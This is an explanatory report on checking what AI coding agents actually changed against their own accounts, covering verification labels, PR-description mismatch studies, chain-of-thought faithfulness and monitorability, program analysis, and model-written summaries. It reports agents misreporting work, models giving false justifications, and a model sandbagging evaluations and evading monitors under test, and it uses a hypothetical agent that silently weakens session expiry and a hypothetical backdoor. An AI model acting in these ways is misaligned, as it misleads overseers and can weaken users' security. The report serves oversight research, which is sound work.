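The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do list complete after editing files, and 186 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. This count comes from the rules and is not corrected for their errors. It may also be higher than the figure for episodes because an agent can mark several items complete and then run one test that covers them all.

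An unproved claim can still be true, since an agent can fix a spelling mistake correctly without running anything afterwards, and the developer may have tested the code outside the agent's session. The prototype can also count a false claim as supported, because it detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. Khan and K S present the work as a pilot study, not an estimate for programmers in general. The first author was both the developer whose sessions they studied and the person who audited the labels.

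Their proposed system, also called Soei, keeps claims separate from evidence. It classes each statement as unknown, inferred, observed, reported or verified, and an agent's statement that it has finished counts only as reported. A report outranks an observation when the statement is about intent, and the order is reversed when the statement is about the world. This seems right, because the agent shouldn't be the final authority on what its edit did.

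In this design, a task moves from "claimed done" to "verified" only if a check passes after the last edit and uses the files the agent changed. Any later edit moves the task back to "claimed done", and a failed check makes the claim "contested". The prototype can't yet apply the "contested" label because it doesn't record whether checks passed.

The invented session edit would meet this standard, because the programmer's test ran and passed after the change. The system could correctly mark the task as verified while the application still accepted expired sessions, because proof that an agent completed its task need not describe everything it changed.

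### Pull requests that don't match their code

A pull-request description is easier to study than a closing summary, because the public record contains both the agent's words and the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They scored how well each description matched its change using three signals between 0 and 1:

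```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope signal compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type signal checks whether the pull request changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type signal compares the description's wording with the labelled purpose of the pull request, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a strong mismatch.

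By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a strong mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the method. In that sample, 74% of the mismatches the method flagged were real, and it found 55% of all the real ones. A rough correction for false alarms and missed mismatches would raise the overall rate to about 2.4%, although the researchers didn't draw the sample in a way that supports an exact figure. The 1.7% also leaves out descriptions that were only partly wrong.

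Gong and colleagues then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Some of the changes described but not made may have been plans, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

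Reviewers seem to catch many of these cases. Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a strong mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The descriptions may not have caused the rejections, because an agent that describes its work badly may also have done it badly. Reviewers can spot an empty diff at a glance, but they have a much harder time noticing when an otherwise accurate description omits an important effect.

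The scoring method has the same weakness. As a description of the session edit, "Fix timing issue in session test" would score zero for file type because it mentions a test and no test file changed. Even with perfect scores on the other two signals, its total would be 0.6, just below the threshold. But "Fix timing issue in session check" would probably pass because it doesn't mention a test, even though it also omits the 30 days.

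### What a chain of thought reveals

The chain of thought is useful as an explanation only if it includes what actually influenced the action. This is true even though the model writes it before acting, which may seem to avoid some of the problems with a report on finished work.

*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, summarises the best-known test, from April 2025. Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked for cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

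However, it may be too strict to judge an explanation unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint. Exame also reports a July 2026 reply in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Another approach is to remove a written step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. The tasks were short questions, such as arithmetic problems and judging the sentiment of a sentence. A step can also be necessary for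 an answer without revealing why an agent chose a risky edit.

Developers have used chains of thought for oversight despite these limits. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, called the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported some reassuring evidence that models were poor at shaping their reasoning text when told to, which would make it harder for them to hide things from a monitor.

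That evidence is out of date for OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

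OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages inside ordinary text. The results therefore don't show that Astra routinely conceals its reasons, but the absence of a suspicious thought is now weaker evidence that the model behaved well. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

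Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one release. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported from the institute's own tests that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

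Even when the agent's reasoning is available, giving it to a second model may not help. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The published results include neither the number of records nor an explanation, so this is only a warning. A plausible rationale may have persuaded the monitor, or the two models may have shared a blind spot because they come from the same family. In other experiments, reading the reasoning sometimes helped a monitor catch problems it had missed when it saw only the actions.

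The agent's reasoning may also be missing. In one model, discussed in a later section, the reasoning was empty before about half of the tool calls.

### Keeping the account as a claim

The agent's account is still useful to an overseer, because a diff rarely shows why a change was made. If the agent gave "the test server's clock runs a month behind" as its reason for the 30 days, a reviewer could investigate that belief, though the agent might have invented the reason.

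Most accounts also seem to be accurate, at least by the crude measures available. About 98% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied had no strong mismatch, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the records that contradicted 52 of the 61 final reports they checked. For a programmer who wants to understand a routine change, an accurate sentence from the agent is often the quickest help. But an overseer can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is accurate.

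Some claims are easy to check. If an agent declares that a command only collects information, but the command contains `rm`, which deletes files, or `git commit`, the harness can reject the call without interpreting the task. This check requires the agent to declare what the command does. A simple rule could also flag "Fix timing issue in session test" because no test file changed.

Checking other claims takes more than a rule. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. A record of the tool call can show whether the agent searched the mailbox and whether the search returned three emails. Someone or something has to read the emails to find out whether they are about the deadline. The record may therefore prove some parts of an agent's sentence without addressing others.

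A log that stores all of the agent's messages may also store secrets. In the Intel sessions, Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 654 of the agent's messages. Their prototype leaves message text out of its permanent log. An organisation that wants to keep the agent's reasons would have to filter the messages for secrets first, and the filter might miss some.

Omissions are harder to catch than false claims. Each part of "Fix timing issue in session check" is defensible, because the edit concerns timing, is in the session check, and resolves the failure that the programmer reported. A program that compared each claim with the diff would find nothing false. It would also find nothing false in a commit message that described only the harmless part of a malicious change. To discover that the application now accepts expired sessions for 30 days, the program would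 have to start from the changed code and look for what the account leaves out.

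## How much of an edit's meaning can be computed without a language model?

Program analysis can start from the changed code without using the agent's account. For the session edit, it can derive almost all of the description "Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire". It does worse on edits with nothing to run, such as a reworded instruction file, and on code whose important inputs are hard to guess.

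The methods range from comparisons that take milliseconds to test runs that take minutes. To show what each one produces, suppose the changed function is named `is_valid` and returns true or false. The only other function that uses it is `require_login`, which runs before the application shows the account page or the change-password page.

### Comparing syntax trees

An ordinary diff compares lines of text. A parser can instead turn each version of a file into an abstract syntax tree, in which every node is a grammatical part of the code and its children are the smaller parts inside it. The old return statement becomes a `return` node whose child is a comparison, and the comparison's children are `now` and `session.expires_at`.

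Falleri, Morandat and colleagues introduced the most widely used tool for comparing such trees, GumTree, in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (2014). It needs the two versions of the file and a parser for the language, and it works like this:

1. It parses both versions into trees.
2. Starting with the largest pieces, it pairs subtrees that are identical in both. In the session file, this pairs every function that the agent left alone.
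3. It then works upwards from the small nodes and pairs larger ones whose contents mostly match, such as the two versions of `is_valid`. Inside each of these it searches for smaller pairs that it missed.
4. From the pairs, it computes an edit script, a list of additions, deletions, moves and changed values that turns the old tree into the new one.

In step 3, GumTree scores how well the contents of two nodes match:

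```
score = 2 × nodes already paired / (nodes below old + nodes below new)
```

If the old `is_valid` had 41 nodes below it, the new one had 49, and GumTree had already paired 36 of them, the score would be 72/90, or 0.8. Falleri and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in their largest evaluation, so the two functions would count as the same function. For the session edit, a simplified edit script would be:

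```
add    GRACE = timedelta(days=30)   before the return statement
add    +                            on the right of the comparison
move   session.expires_at           under the +
add    GRACE                        under the +
```

A program can describe this edit as "Adds a constant, GRACE (30 days), and adds it to the right side of a comparison in is_valid". That is better than "Edit auth/session.py", but the reader still has to work out whether sessions now last longer or shorter.

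Finding the shortest edit script is too slow once moves are allowed, so GumTree uses rules of thumb. Three of the researchers rated its output on 144 pairs of Java files, and at least two of them thought it explained the change well for 137 pairs. However, they were rating their own tool, on files that contained only one change each.

Larger changes are harder to match correctly. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) established the correct pairs for 988 Java commits and counted how often each tool got every pair in a commit right. GumTree's faster mode did so for 63.3% of the bug fixes but only 8.5% of the commits that reorganised code. Its default mode did so for 18.1% and 4.8%, and the paper's own tool, RefactoringMiner, for 85.9% and 70.2%.

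This is a strict measure, since one wrong pair makes the whole commit count as wrong. A script with a wrong pair still turns the old file into the new one, but a reader may conclude from it that a line "moved" when the programmer deleted it and wrote a similar one elsewhere. An agent that tidies a file while fixing a bug would produce this sort of mixed change.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. Falleri and colleagues measured means of 20 milliseconds per file change on one Java project and 74 on a JavaScript one. In *srcDiff*, Decker, Al-Ramadan and colleagues (2026) found GumTree 3.0.0 slower, at 1,140 seconds for 1,307 pairs of Java files, or 0.87 seconds each. GumTree's slower default mode may explain part of the gap. Their own tool, srcDiff, took 82 seconds on the same files. At the rates they measured, 2,000 edits would take about two minutes with srcDiff and half an hour with GumTree.

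Decker and colleagues also argue that the shortest edit script is often not the clearest. If a programmer puts an existing statement inside a new `if`, srcDiff marks the `if` as new and the statement as unchanged, even when a shorter script exists. In their earlier study, 69 participants compared four tools on 14 real changes and rated srcDiff the most understandable overall.

Most tree-comparison tools drop comments, because comments aren't in the tree. Dropping them would keep an agent's remark about clock drift out of the description, but it would also hide a comment like `# type: ignore`, which makes a Python type checker skip a line.

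### Recognising a harmless reorganisation

A refactoring is a change to the structure of code that is meant to preserve its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. RefactoringMiner detects refactorings by pairing statements from the code before and after an edit. Where two statements differ, it tries replacing parts of one with parts of the other and accepts the pair only if the statements become identical. The replacements then show which refactoring took place.

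This distinguishes the two edits that looked the same in the repaired log. One edit only named the expiry time. Replacing `session.expires_at` with `expiry` in the old return statement gives the new one, and the added line defines `expiry` as `session.expires_at`. Programmers call this pattern Extract Variable. The edit with `GRACE` doesn't fit the pattern, because `timedelta(days=30)` doesn't appear in the old function.

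A refactoring label describes a pattern in the edit but doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same. If someone extracts a function call into a variable and places the new line above an `if`, the call may now run in cases where it didn't before. A commit can also contain both a rename and a changed constant, so describing it as "only refactoring" is wrong unless the detected refactorings account for every line of the diff.

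Refactoring detection is quite reliable for Java. On Alikhanifard and Tsantalis's benchmark, 99.6% of the statement pairs that RefactoringMiner found around refactorings were correct, and it found 99.4% of the correct ones. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) tested it on a harder case, several commits merged into one. The researchers checked 55 detections from one project by hand and confirmed 53. One of the errors was a reported rename of a test that had not been renamed. Describing a whole session at once in a log would pose the same difficulty.

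Refactoring detectors are weaker for Python, the language of the session file. One approach converts Python to Java and then runs RefactoringMiner. *Detecting Refactoring Commits in Machine Learning Python Projects* (2024) cites an evaluation in which 71.7% of the approach's detections were correct and it found only 50.1% of the refactorings. PyRef, a detector written for Python, does better, but according to *Refactoring Detection in C++ Programs with RefactoringMiner++* (2025) it covers only nine types of refactoring, all related to methods. So it would have no label for the edit with `expiry`.

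*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the detector RefactoringMiner on Java code written by coding agents and found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits. Of these, 18,801 (37%) were in commits that did not state refactoring as an aim, so a reader who relied on the stated aim would not have expected them.

### Checking interfaces, types and packages

Some changes matter because other code depends on what changed. If an agent removes a parameter from a function, every program that still supplies it will fail. A tool can detect such changes by listing the functions, parameters and classes in each version's syntax tree and comparing the lists.

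Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, built a tool that uses 17 patterns to detect Python changes that could break other code. They ran it on 60,324 file changes and got 3,538 detections. Two reviewers checked a random sample of 94 detections; one confirmed 90 and the other 88. They did not check the changes without a detection, so nobody knows how many breaking changes the tool missed. The tool also flags a removed function even if no other program used it.

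The tool flagged 3.45% of the agents' file changes and 7.40% of the humans'. In routine maintenance, however, it flagged more of the agents' changes (9.35%) than the humans' (4.95%). An overseer might expect work labelled as maintenance to be safe to skim, so it helps that the check takes little enough compute to run on all of it.

A type checker can also report what kind of value each function returns before and after an edit, and a program can compare the project's lists of package versions from before and after. The result is usually a plain fact, such as "Upgrades the payment library from version 4 to version 5".

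These checks all find nothing in the session edit. The function keeps its name and parameters, still returns true or false, and needs no new package. A log entry of "no interface change, no new packages" would be accurate but might well reassure a reader who should be worried.

### Tracing which callers a change reaches

A call graph shows which functions call which others. Following the calls backwards from a changed function gives a list of the places the change could affect. For the session edit, this leads from `is_valid` to `require_login`, and then to the account and change-password pages. A reader learns much more about the stakes from "can affect the change-password page" than from a file path.

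*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that finds which public functions in a Python library lead to a changed private function, which outside code isn't supposed to call directly. The tool follows the private function's callers until it reaches public functions, discards routes that loop back on themselves, and keeps the five shortest. For a real change to marshmallow, a data validation library, it found that the public function `validate` leads to the changed private function `_run_validator`.

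The list contains places the edit could affect, and the edit with `expiry` would produce the same list. It may also be incomplete, because a call graph built only from reading the code can miss some links. Python programs can choose at run time which function to call, and web frameworks often look up the function for a page in a table of addresses.

### Running the old and new versions

The most direct way to learn what an edit does is to run both versions on the same input. Hu and colleagues count a behavioural difference if:

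- both versions finish but their outputs differ
- one version ends in an error and the other doesn't
- both end in errors, but of different types

Their tool first removes incidental details such as timestamps from the outputs. It also reruns each test on both versions and discards the test if either version's result changes, since a difference between the versions could then be due to chance. Removing timestamps could hide an edit to code like the session file if the edit changed only a printed expiry date.

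To test `is_valid`, a program would fix the clock, so that both versions receive the same `now`, and create sessions with different expiry times:

| Session's expiry time | Old version | Edit with `GRACE` | Edit with `expiry` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day from now | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 1 day ago | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| 29 days ago | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| 31 days ago | rejected | rejected | rejected |

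The second and third rows show what the edit with `GRACE` changed, whatever name the agent gave the constant.

Somebody or something has to choose the inputs. They can come from the project's existing tests or from random generation. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) also lists search methods and symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead the program down a particular path. For code as simple as the session check, a solver could find every input on which the versions disagree:

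```
expires_at <= now < expires_at + 30 days
```

Most real functions are too complicated for this, so DiffTestGen has a language model write the tests, using the diff and the routes from the call graph. It then reports which changed lines the tests didn't reach so that the model can try again. The comparison is still mechanical, so a badly chosen test may find nothing, but it can't make the old version accept a session which that version rejects.

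Hu and colleagues ran the tool on 463 pull requests from four Python projects and found a behavioural difference in 78.2% of them. Most of the improvement over an earlier tool came from the call graph routes. On the larger of their two datasets, the earlier tool exposed differences in 251 of 439 pull requests. Adding the routes raised this to 330, and then adding the feedback on unreached lines raised it to 350.

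That leaves 89 pull requests where DiffTestGen found no difference. In 69 of them, the two comparison tools found none either, and most of these changes were refactorings, type improvements and the like, which may have had no visible effect. In the other 20, at least one comparison tool found a difference. So there was a difference in at least 22% of the cases where DiffTestGen found none.

Each pull request took about 16 minutes and cost $0.041. At that rate, a day's 2,000 edits would cost $82 and take about 22 days of running time, so an organisation would have to spread the work over many machines. It would be more practical to compare versions once at the end of a session, or only for edits to code that someone has marked as sensitive. However, comparing only at the end can't show which edit caused a difference.

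### Turning facts into a sentence

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from recorded facts. The simplest one for a behavioural difference would be:

```
{function} returned {old} for {input} and now returns {new}.
```

For the session edit, this gives "is_valid returned False for expires_at = now - 1 day and now returns True". It is accurate, but only a programmer could read it quickly. To get plainer language, someone who knows the application has to write down once what the values mean:

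```
is_valid = True         ->  "accepts"
is_valid = False        ->  "rejects"
expires_at = now - {N}  ->  "a login session that expired {N} ago"
```

A second template, "Before: {old} {input}. Now: {new} it.", then produces "Before: rejects a login session that expired 1 day ago. Now: accepts it." If a solver has established the full range, a template for ranges can produce "Accepts login sessions for up to 30 days after they expire". If the program has only tried four sessions, it should describe only those four.

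Different edits will need templates of different depth. A sensible program would use a behavioural difference when it has one and fall back to less informative facts when it doesn't:

| Method | Edit with `GRACE` | Edit with `expiry` |
|---|---|---|
| Running both versions | Before: rejects a login session that expired 1 day ago. Now: accepts it. | No difference in 4 tests. |
| Caller tracing | Can affect the account and change-password pages. | Can affect the account and change-password pages. |
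| Interface check | No change to the interface. | No change to the interface. |
| Refactoring detection | No known refactoring. | Gives `session.expires_at` the name `expiry`. |
| Tree comparison | Adds `GRACE` (30 days) to a comparison. | Adds `expiry` and uses it in a comparison. |

For the edit with `expiry`, the most useful entry would probably combine two rows: "Gives session.expires_at the name expiry. No difference in 4 tests."

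A template can't add a claim that isn't in the facts, and the same facts always give the same sentence. The agent has little influence over the wording, provided it can't edit the list of phrases. The drawback is that somebody has to write phrases for each important function and keep them up to date. An edit to a function that has no phrases will get the programmer's version of the sentence.

### Where the analysis runs out

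A perfect version of these tools is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Nor can any procedure always decide whether two programs behave alike. If one could, it could compare a program that prints 0 with another that silently runs some program X and then prints 0. These two behave alike exactly when X finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

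The theorem still allows answers in many particular cases, as the formula for the session edit shows. Its main consequence for an overseer is that one input on which the versions differ proves the edit changed the code's behavior, but agreement on any number of inputs may prove nothing about the others.

An agent could exploit this deliberately or run into it by accident. If an edit made `is_valid` accept every session for a user called `svc-backup`, tests that used other names would show no difference. The tree comparison would still show the new condition, so the shallow methods are worth keeping even when the deep ones are available.

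Measuring which lines the tests run only partly solves the problem. Hu and colleagues add up the changed lines that a test runs across both versions and divide by the total number of changed lines. The session edit has one changed line in the old version and two in the new, and any call to `is_valid` runs all three. A test with a session that expires tomorrow would therefore score 100%, even though it would find no difference between the versions.

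Outside ordinary code, there is less to analyse:

- In a configuration file, a parser can report that `timeout` went from 30 to 3000. Whether that means seconds or minutes, and what happens when the time is up, depends on the program that reads the file.
- In prose, such as the agent instructions in SafeDep's example, a program can list the changed words. It has no syntax tree for "skip the slow tests" and no function to run.
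- A shell command has a name and arguments that a program can parse, but its effect depends on the state of the machine. If the command sends an email or changes a live database, running it twice to compare the results would do further damage.

Even for ordinary code, someone has to install both versions, with all the packages they need, somewhere the agent's code can do no harm. Hu and colleagues limited their tool to changes in at most three Python source files, not counting tests. Code could also detect that it is running in a test environment and behave differently there.

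The methods don't show whether anyone wanted the effect either. *Testora* (2025) addresses this by comparing each behavioural difference with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. Hu and colleagues ran its classifier, which uses a language model, on 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. It classified seven as containing unintended changes. But when an agent writes the pull request, most of that text is the agent's account. If the agent had written "add a 30-day grace period", the change to the session check would count as intended, although the programmer had only asked for a passing test. An overseer would do better to compare the difference with the programmer's request.

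The methods also don't rank effects by importance. DiffTestGen produced 4,189 tests that exposed a difference across 350 pull requests, or about 12 for each, and many of them showed the same difference as another test. In a template, "accepts expired sessions" and "prints the date in a different format" have the same form. A program can list the first above the second only if someone has written a rule that `is_valid` matters more than the date format, or if it uses a language model to choose.

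## Can a second language model describe the edit?

A second language model can read the session diff and write "Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire" without anyone first preparing a list of phrases for `is_valid`. It can also describe edits that program analysis handles badly, such as a reworded instruction file. But it is less reliable than a template, because it can write a fluent sentence that is false.

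Some coding agents already have a feature like this, and researchers have long worked on generating commit messages from diffs. Both are useful evidence, although they were usually meant to save programmers time, not to check on an agent.

### From a diff to a stored sentence

A describer for an audit trail would work in five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. The diff should come from the harness's stored copies of the file, not from the agent's request. The agent's messages stay out.
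2. Add surrounding code. The changed lines alone don't show that `is_valid` decides who is logged in, but the functions that call it do. Facts from program analysis, such as a tested difference between the two versions, can also go in here.
3. Prompt the model for the effect of the change.
4. Check the output. A program can reject an empty answer or an error message, and it can compare some details with the diff.
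5. Store the sentence beside the diff, with the hashes of both file versions, the prompt and the name of the describer model. An auditor can then repeat the step with another model.

The prompt for step 3 might be:

```
State what the program does differently after this change.
Write one sentence for a reader who hasn't seen the code.
After each claim, list the lines that support it.
If the effect depends on code not included here, name that code.
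```

The last line is there because the sentence about expired sessions would be false if another part of the application rejected them first.

Some harnesses make it fairly easy to keep the agent's messages out of the describer's input. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code hook that runs after a tool call receives the tool's name, input and response, with no field for the agent's message. The hook also receives the path of the transcript, so the developer has to make sure the describer never opens that file. The tool input can also contain the agent's words if the harness requires a "reason" or "summary" with each call, and the developer would have to remove those arguments.

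### The labels in Qwen Code and Claude Code

Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes a short label for each batch of tool calls. The feature's user guide, *Tool-Use Summaries*, gives examples such as "Created signup endpoint" and "Fixed NPE in UserService" (NPE stands for null pointer exception, a common Java error).

Qwen's *Tool-Use Summary Design* explains how the feature works. When a batch finishes, the program calls a "fast model", which is usually smaller and cheaper than the one running the agent. It supplies:

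- the name, arguments and result of each successful tool call, with each field cut to 300 characters
- the first 200 characters of the agent's latest message, as an "intent prefix"
- an instruction to write a past-tense label of 30 characters, in the style of a commit's subject line

The call takes about a second and runs while the main model is working on its next response, so the user doesn't wait for it. The program then keeps the first line of the answer, strips bullets, quotation marks and prefixes such as "Summary:", discards anything that resembles an error message, and cuts the rest at 100 characters. None of these steps compares the label with the tool calls.

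Qwen puts the cost at roughly $0.001 per batch, so labelling 2,000 batches would cost about $2.

According to the design document, Claude Code has a similar feature with the same prompt, 300-character limit and intent prefix. Claude Code's version uses Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and is off by default, while Qwen Code's is on. Anthropic's own documentation confirms that Claude Code has a message type for these summaries, but describes it only as "Summary of tool usage in a conversation." The documentation for an unofficial client library, HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.ToolUseSummaryMessage*, adds that each summary includes the identifiers of the tool calls it covers, and gives the example "Read 3 files and edited 1 file". The account of Claude Code's model and inputs therefore comes from a competitor's analysis.

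Qwen Code's labels are a display aid and would need changes to serve as audit records. The program doesn't save them with the session, so they disappear when the user resumes it. If the compact view merges several batches, it shows only the label of the first. When the main agent hands work to a subagent (a helper agent with its own tool calls), the user may see "Ran research-agent" and nothing about the individual actions. The fast model never receives the failed calls. Saving the labels would be easy, but labelling every subagent's work would multiply model calls, which is one reason Qwen gives for not labelling it.

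### What the inputs let in and leave out

The intent prefix gives the fast model the agent's own account. Suppose the agent writes "I'll fix the timing issue in the session test" and then makes the 30-day edit. The sentence fits within 200 characters, so the fast model receives it along with the edit. A natural label would be "Fixed session test timing", which repeats the agent's account even though another model wrote it.

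Qwen's developers include the prefix so that the label conveys the intent of a batch at a glance. This is sensible, because four file reads don't reveal an intent by themselves. But the prefix does harm when an overseer suspects that the intent and the effect differ.

The 300-character limit can cut off the change itself. The arguments for the session edit come to about 190 characters, so the fast model would receive all of them. But if the agent had replaced the whole function instead of just its last line, the old text alone could fill the 300 characters. The model could still write "Fixed session test timing" based on the path, some of the old code and the agent's stated intention, without receiving any of the new code. Cutting the results could also hide a failed test, because test programs usually print their totals at the end.

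A higher limit helps with most edits, but an agent can generate a file of 5,000 lines. The harness could split a large edit by function and describe each part. It should at least record that it cut the input, so readers don't mistake a description of the beginning of an edit for a description of the whole edit.

The limit on the label's length matters less. "Allowed expired logins 30 days" is clumsy, but it describes the effect in exactly 30 characters.

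### What changed and why

Commit-message generation is the task of writing a message from a diff. Public projects supply plenty of examples, since every commit pairs a diff with the message its author wrote. Researchers usually distinguish the part of a message that describes what the commit changed from the part that explains why. A model can find the change in the diff, but the reason for it is often recorded somewhere else or was never written down.

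Recent studies have therefore given the model more information. *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (2025) retrieves related code from the rest of the project and tests the method with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, all well behind current models. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) adds the issue (the bug report or request that the commit responds to) to the model's input.

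For the session edit, the retrieved code could include `require_login`, which would help a model explain that the edit affects who can open an account page. The programmer's request to make the failing test pass would serve as the issue. The agent didn't write that request, but it could still bias the description, because a model that knows the goal was to repair a test may describe whatever it sees as a repair. It is probably safer to ask for the edit's effect first, without showing the request, and to compare the two in a separate call.

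Neither input shows why the agent chose 30 days. If the describer model adds "to allow for clock differences between servers", that is a guess. An audit trail should therefore use the model only to describe what the edit changed, including the consequences.

### Ratings by people

In many studies, people rate the generated messages. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), three volunteers scored each message from 1 to 5 for informativeness, conciseness and expressiveness, without knowing which model had written it. *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* uses clarity, completeness and correctness, and its definition of correctness covers invented content. *CAMGen* (2026) has raters score 50 commits from 0 to 4, with separate scores for content coverage, the reason for the change and its impact.

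Of these, impact is probably closest to what an audit trail's reader needs. The description "Adds 30 days to the expiry comparison" would deserve a full score for content coverage but a low one for impact.

An average rating doesn't give the share of descriptions that would mislead a reader. An average of 4.5 out of 5 could mean that every description had a small flaw, or that one in eight got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. A small sample also leaves the error rate uncertain. Even if none of 50 descriptions contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which at 2,000 edits a day would mean almost 120 descriptions with serious errors.

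### Why resemblance to a human message misleads

Rating by hand is slow, so most studies also compute how closely a generated message resembles the one the author wrote. The best-known score, BLEU, comes from machine translation. For a generated message at least as long as the author's, it is:

```
BLEU = (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)
```

Here p1 is the share of single words in the generated message that also occur in the author's message, p2 is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on. Suppose a programmer had made the session edit and written "Accept expired sessions for 30 days". Two generated messages would score as follows:

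| Generated message | Matching words | Matching pairs | BLEU | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject expired sessions for 30 days | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.76 | No |
| Users stay logged in for a month after their login times out | 1 of 12 | 0 of 11 | 0 | Yes |

The false message scores (5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4), or 0.76, because only one of its words is wrong. The true message shares no pair of adjacent words with the programmer's, so it scores zero.

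The other common scores have related problems. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two messages share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the false message shares five of its six words with the author's. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the author's message the generated one covers. If the author had added "because the test server's clock runs slow", the message would have 13 words, and an exact copy of its first six would cover less than half of it despite being entirely right about what changed. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in cases where METEOR disagreed with human judgement. METEOR was still the best of the automatic scores the paper tested, and BLEU had the weakest correlation with people's ratings of the "what".

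A more basic objection for oversight is that the author's message is the author's own account. If an agent had made the commit, a describer model would be scored against the agent's message, "Fix timing issue in session test", and would get a perfect score by repeating it. Training a model to match authors' messages could teach it to leave out what authors leave out.

A language model can act as the judge instead, and it does better. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* reports a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.65 for the "what" and 0.78 for the "why", where 1 would mean the model and the people ranked the messages identically. The "what" matters more for an audit trail, and its correlation is the lower of the two. A judge that ranks most messages sensibly can also still miss a rare false one.

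Comparing meanings automatically isn't yet a substitute. A program can turn two texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how close they are. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull-request descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs, and suggests flagging the cases where the similarity is unusually low. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model on the pull requests described earlier, it flagged 60% of them as mismatched. In their hand-labelled sample, it found 79% of the real mismatches, but only 8% of its flags were correct. Another embedding model or threshold might do better, but a sentence about session timing would still be close in meaning to an edit about session timing even if it omitted the 30 days.

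### Invented and missing content

In research on language models, hallucination usually means output that is fluent but unfaithful to the input. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from factual errors, where the model is wrong about general knowledge. Either can make a description of the edit wrong, since a model may misread the diff, or may read it correctly but be mistaken about what a library function does.

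Some invented statements contradict the diff, and others add something that the diff neither supports nor rules out. *HalluJudge* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting hallucinations in automated code review, gives an example involving a small Java change. The new code fetches a user's record asynchronously, so the program doesn't have to wait, and returns a server error if the fetch fails. The model's review comment says the change looks open to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a program's input, and recommends safer database queries, although the diff contains no database query. A hurried reader might well believe the comment because it uses the right vocabulary and names a function that is in the changed line.

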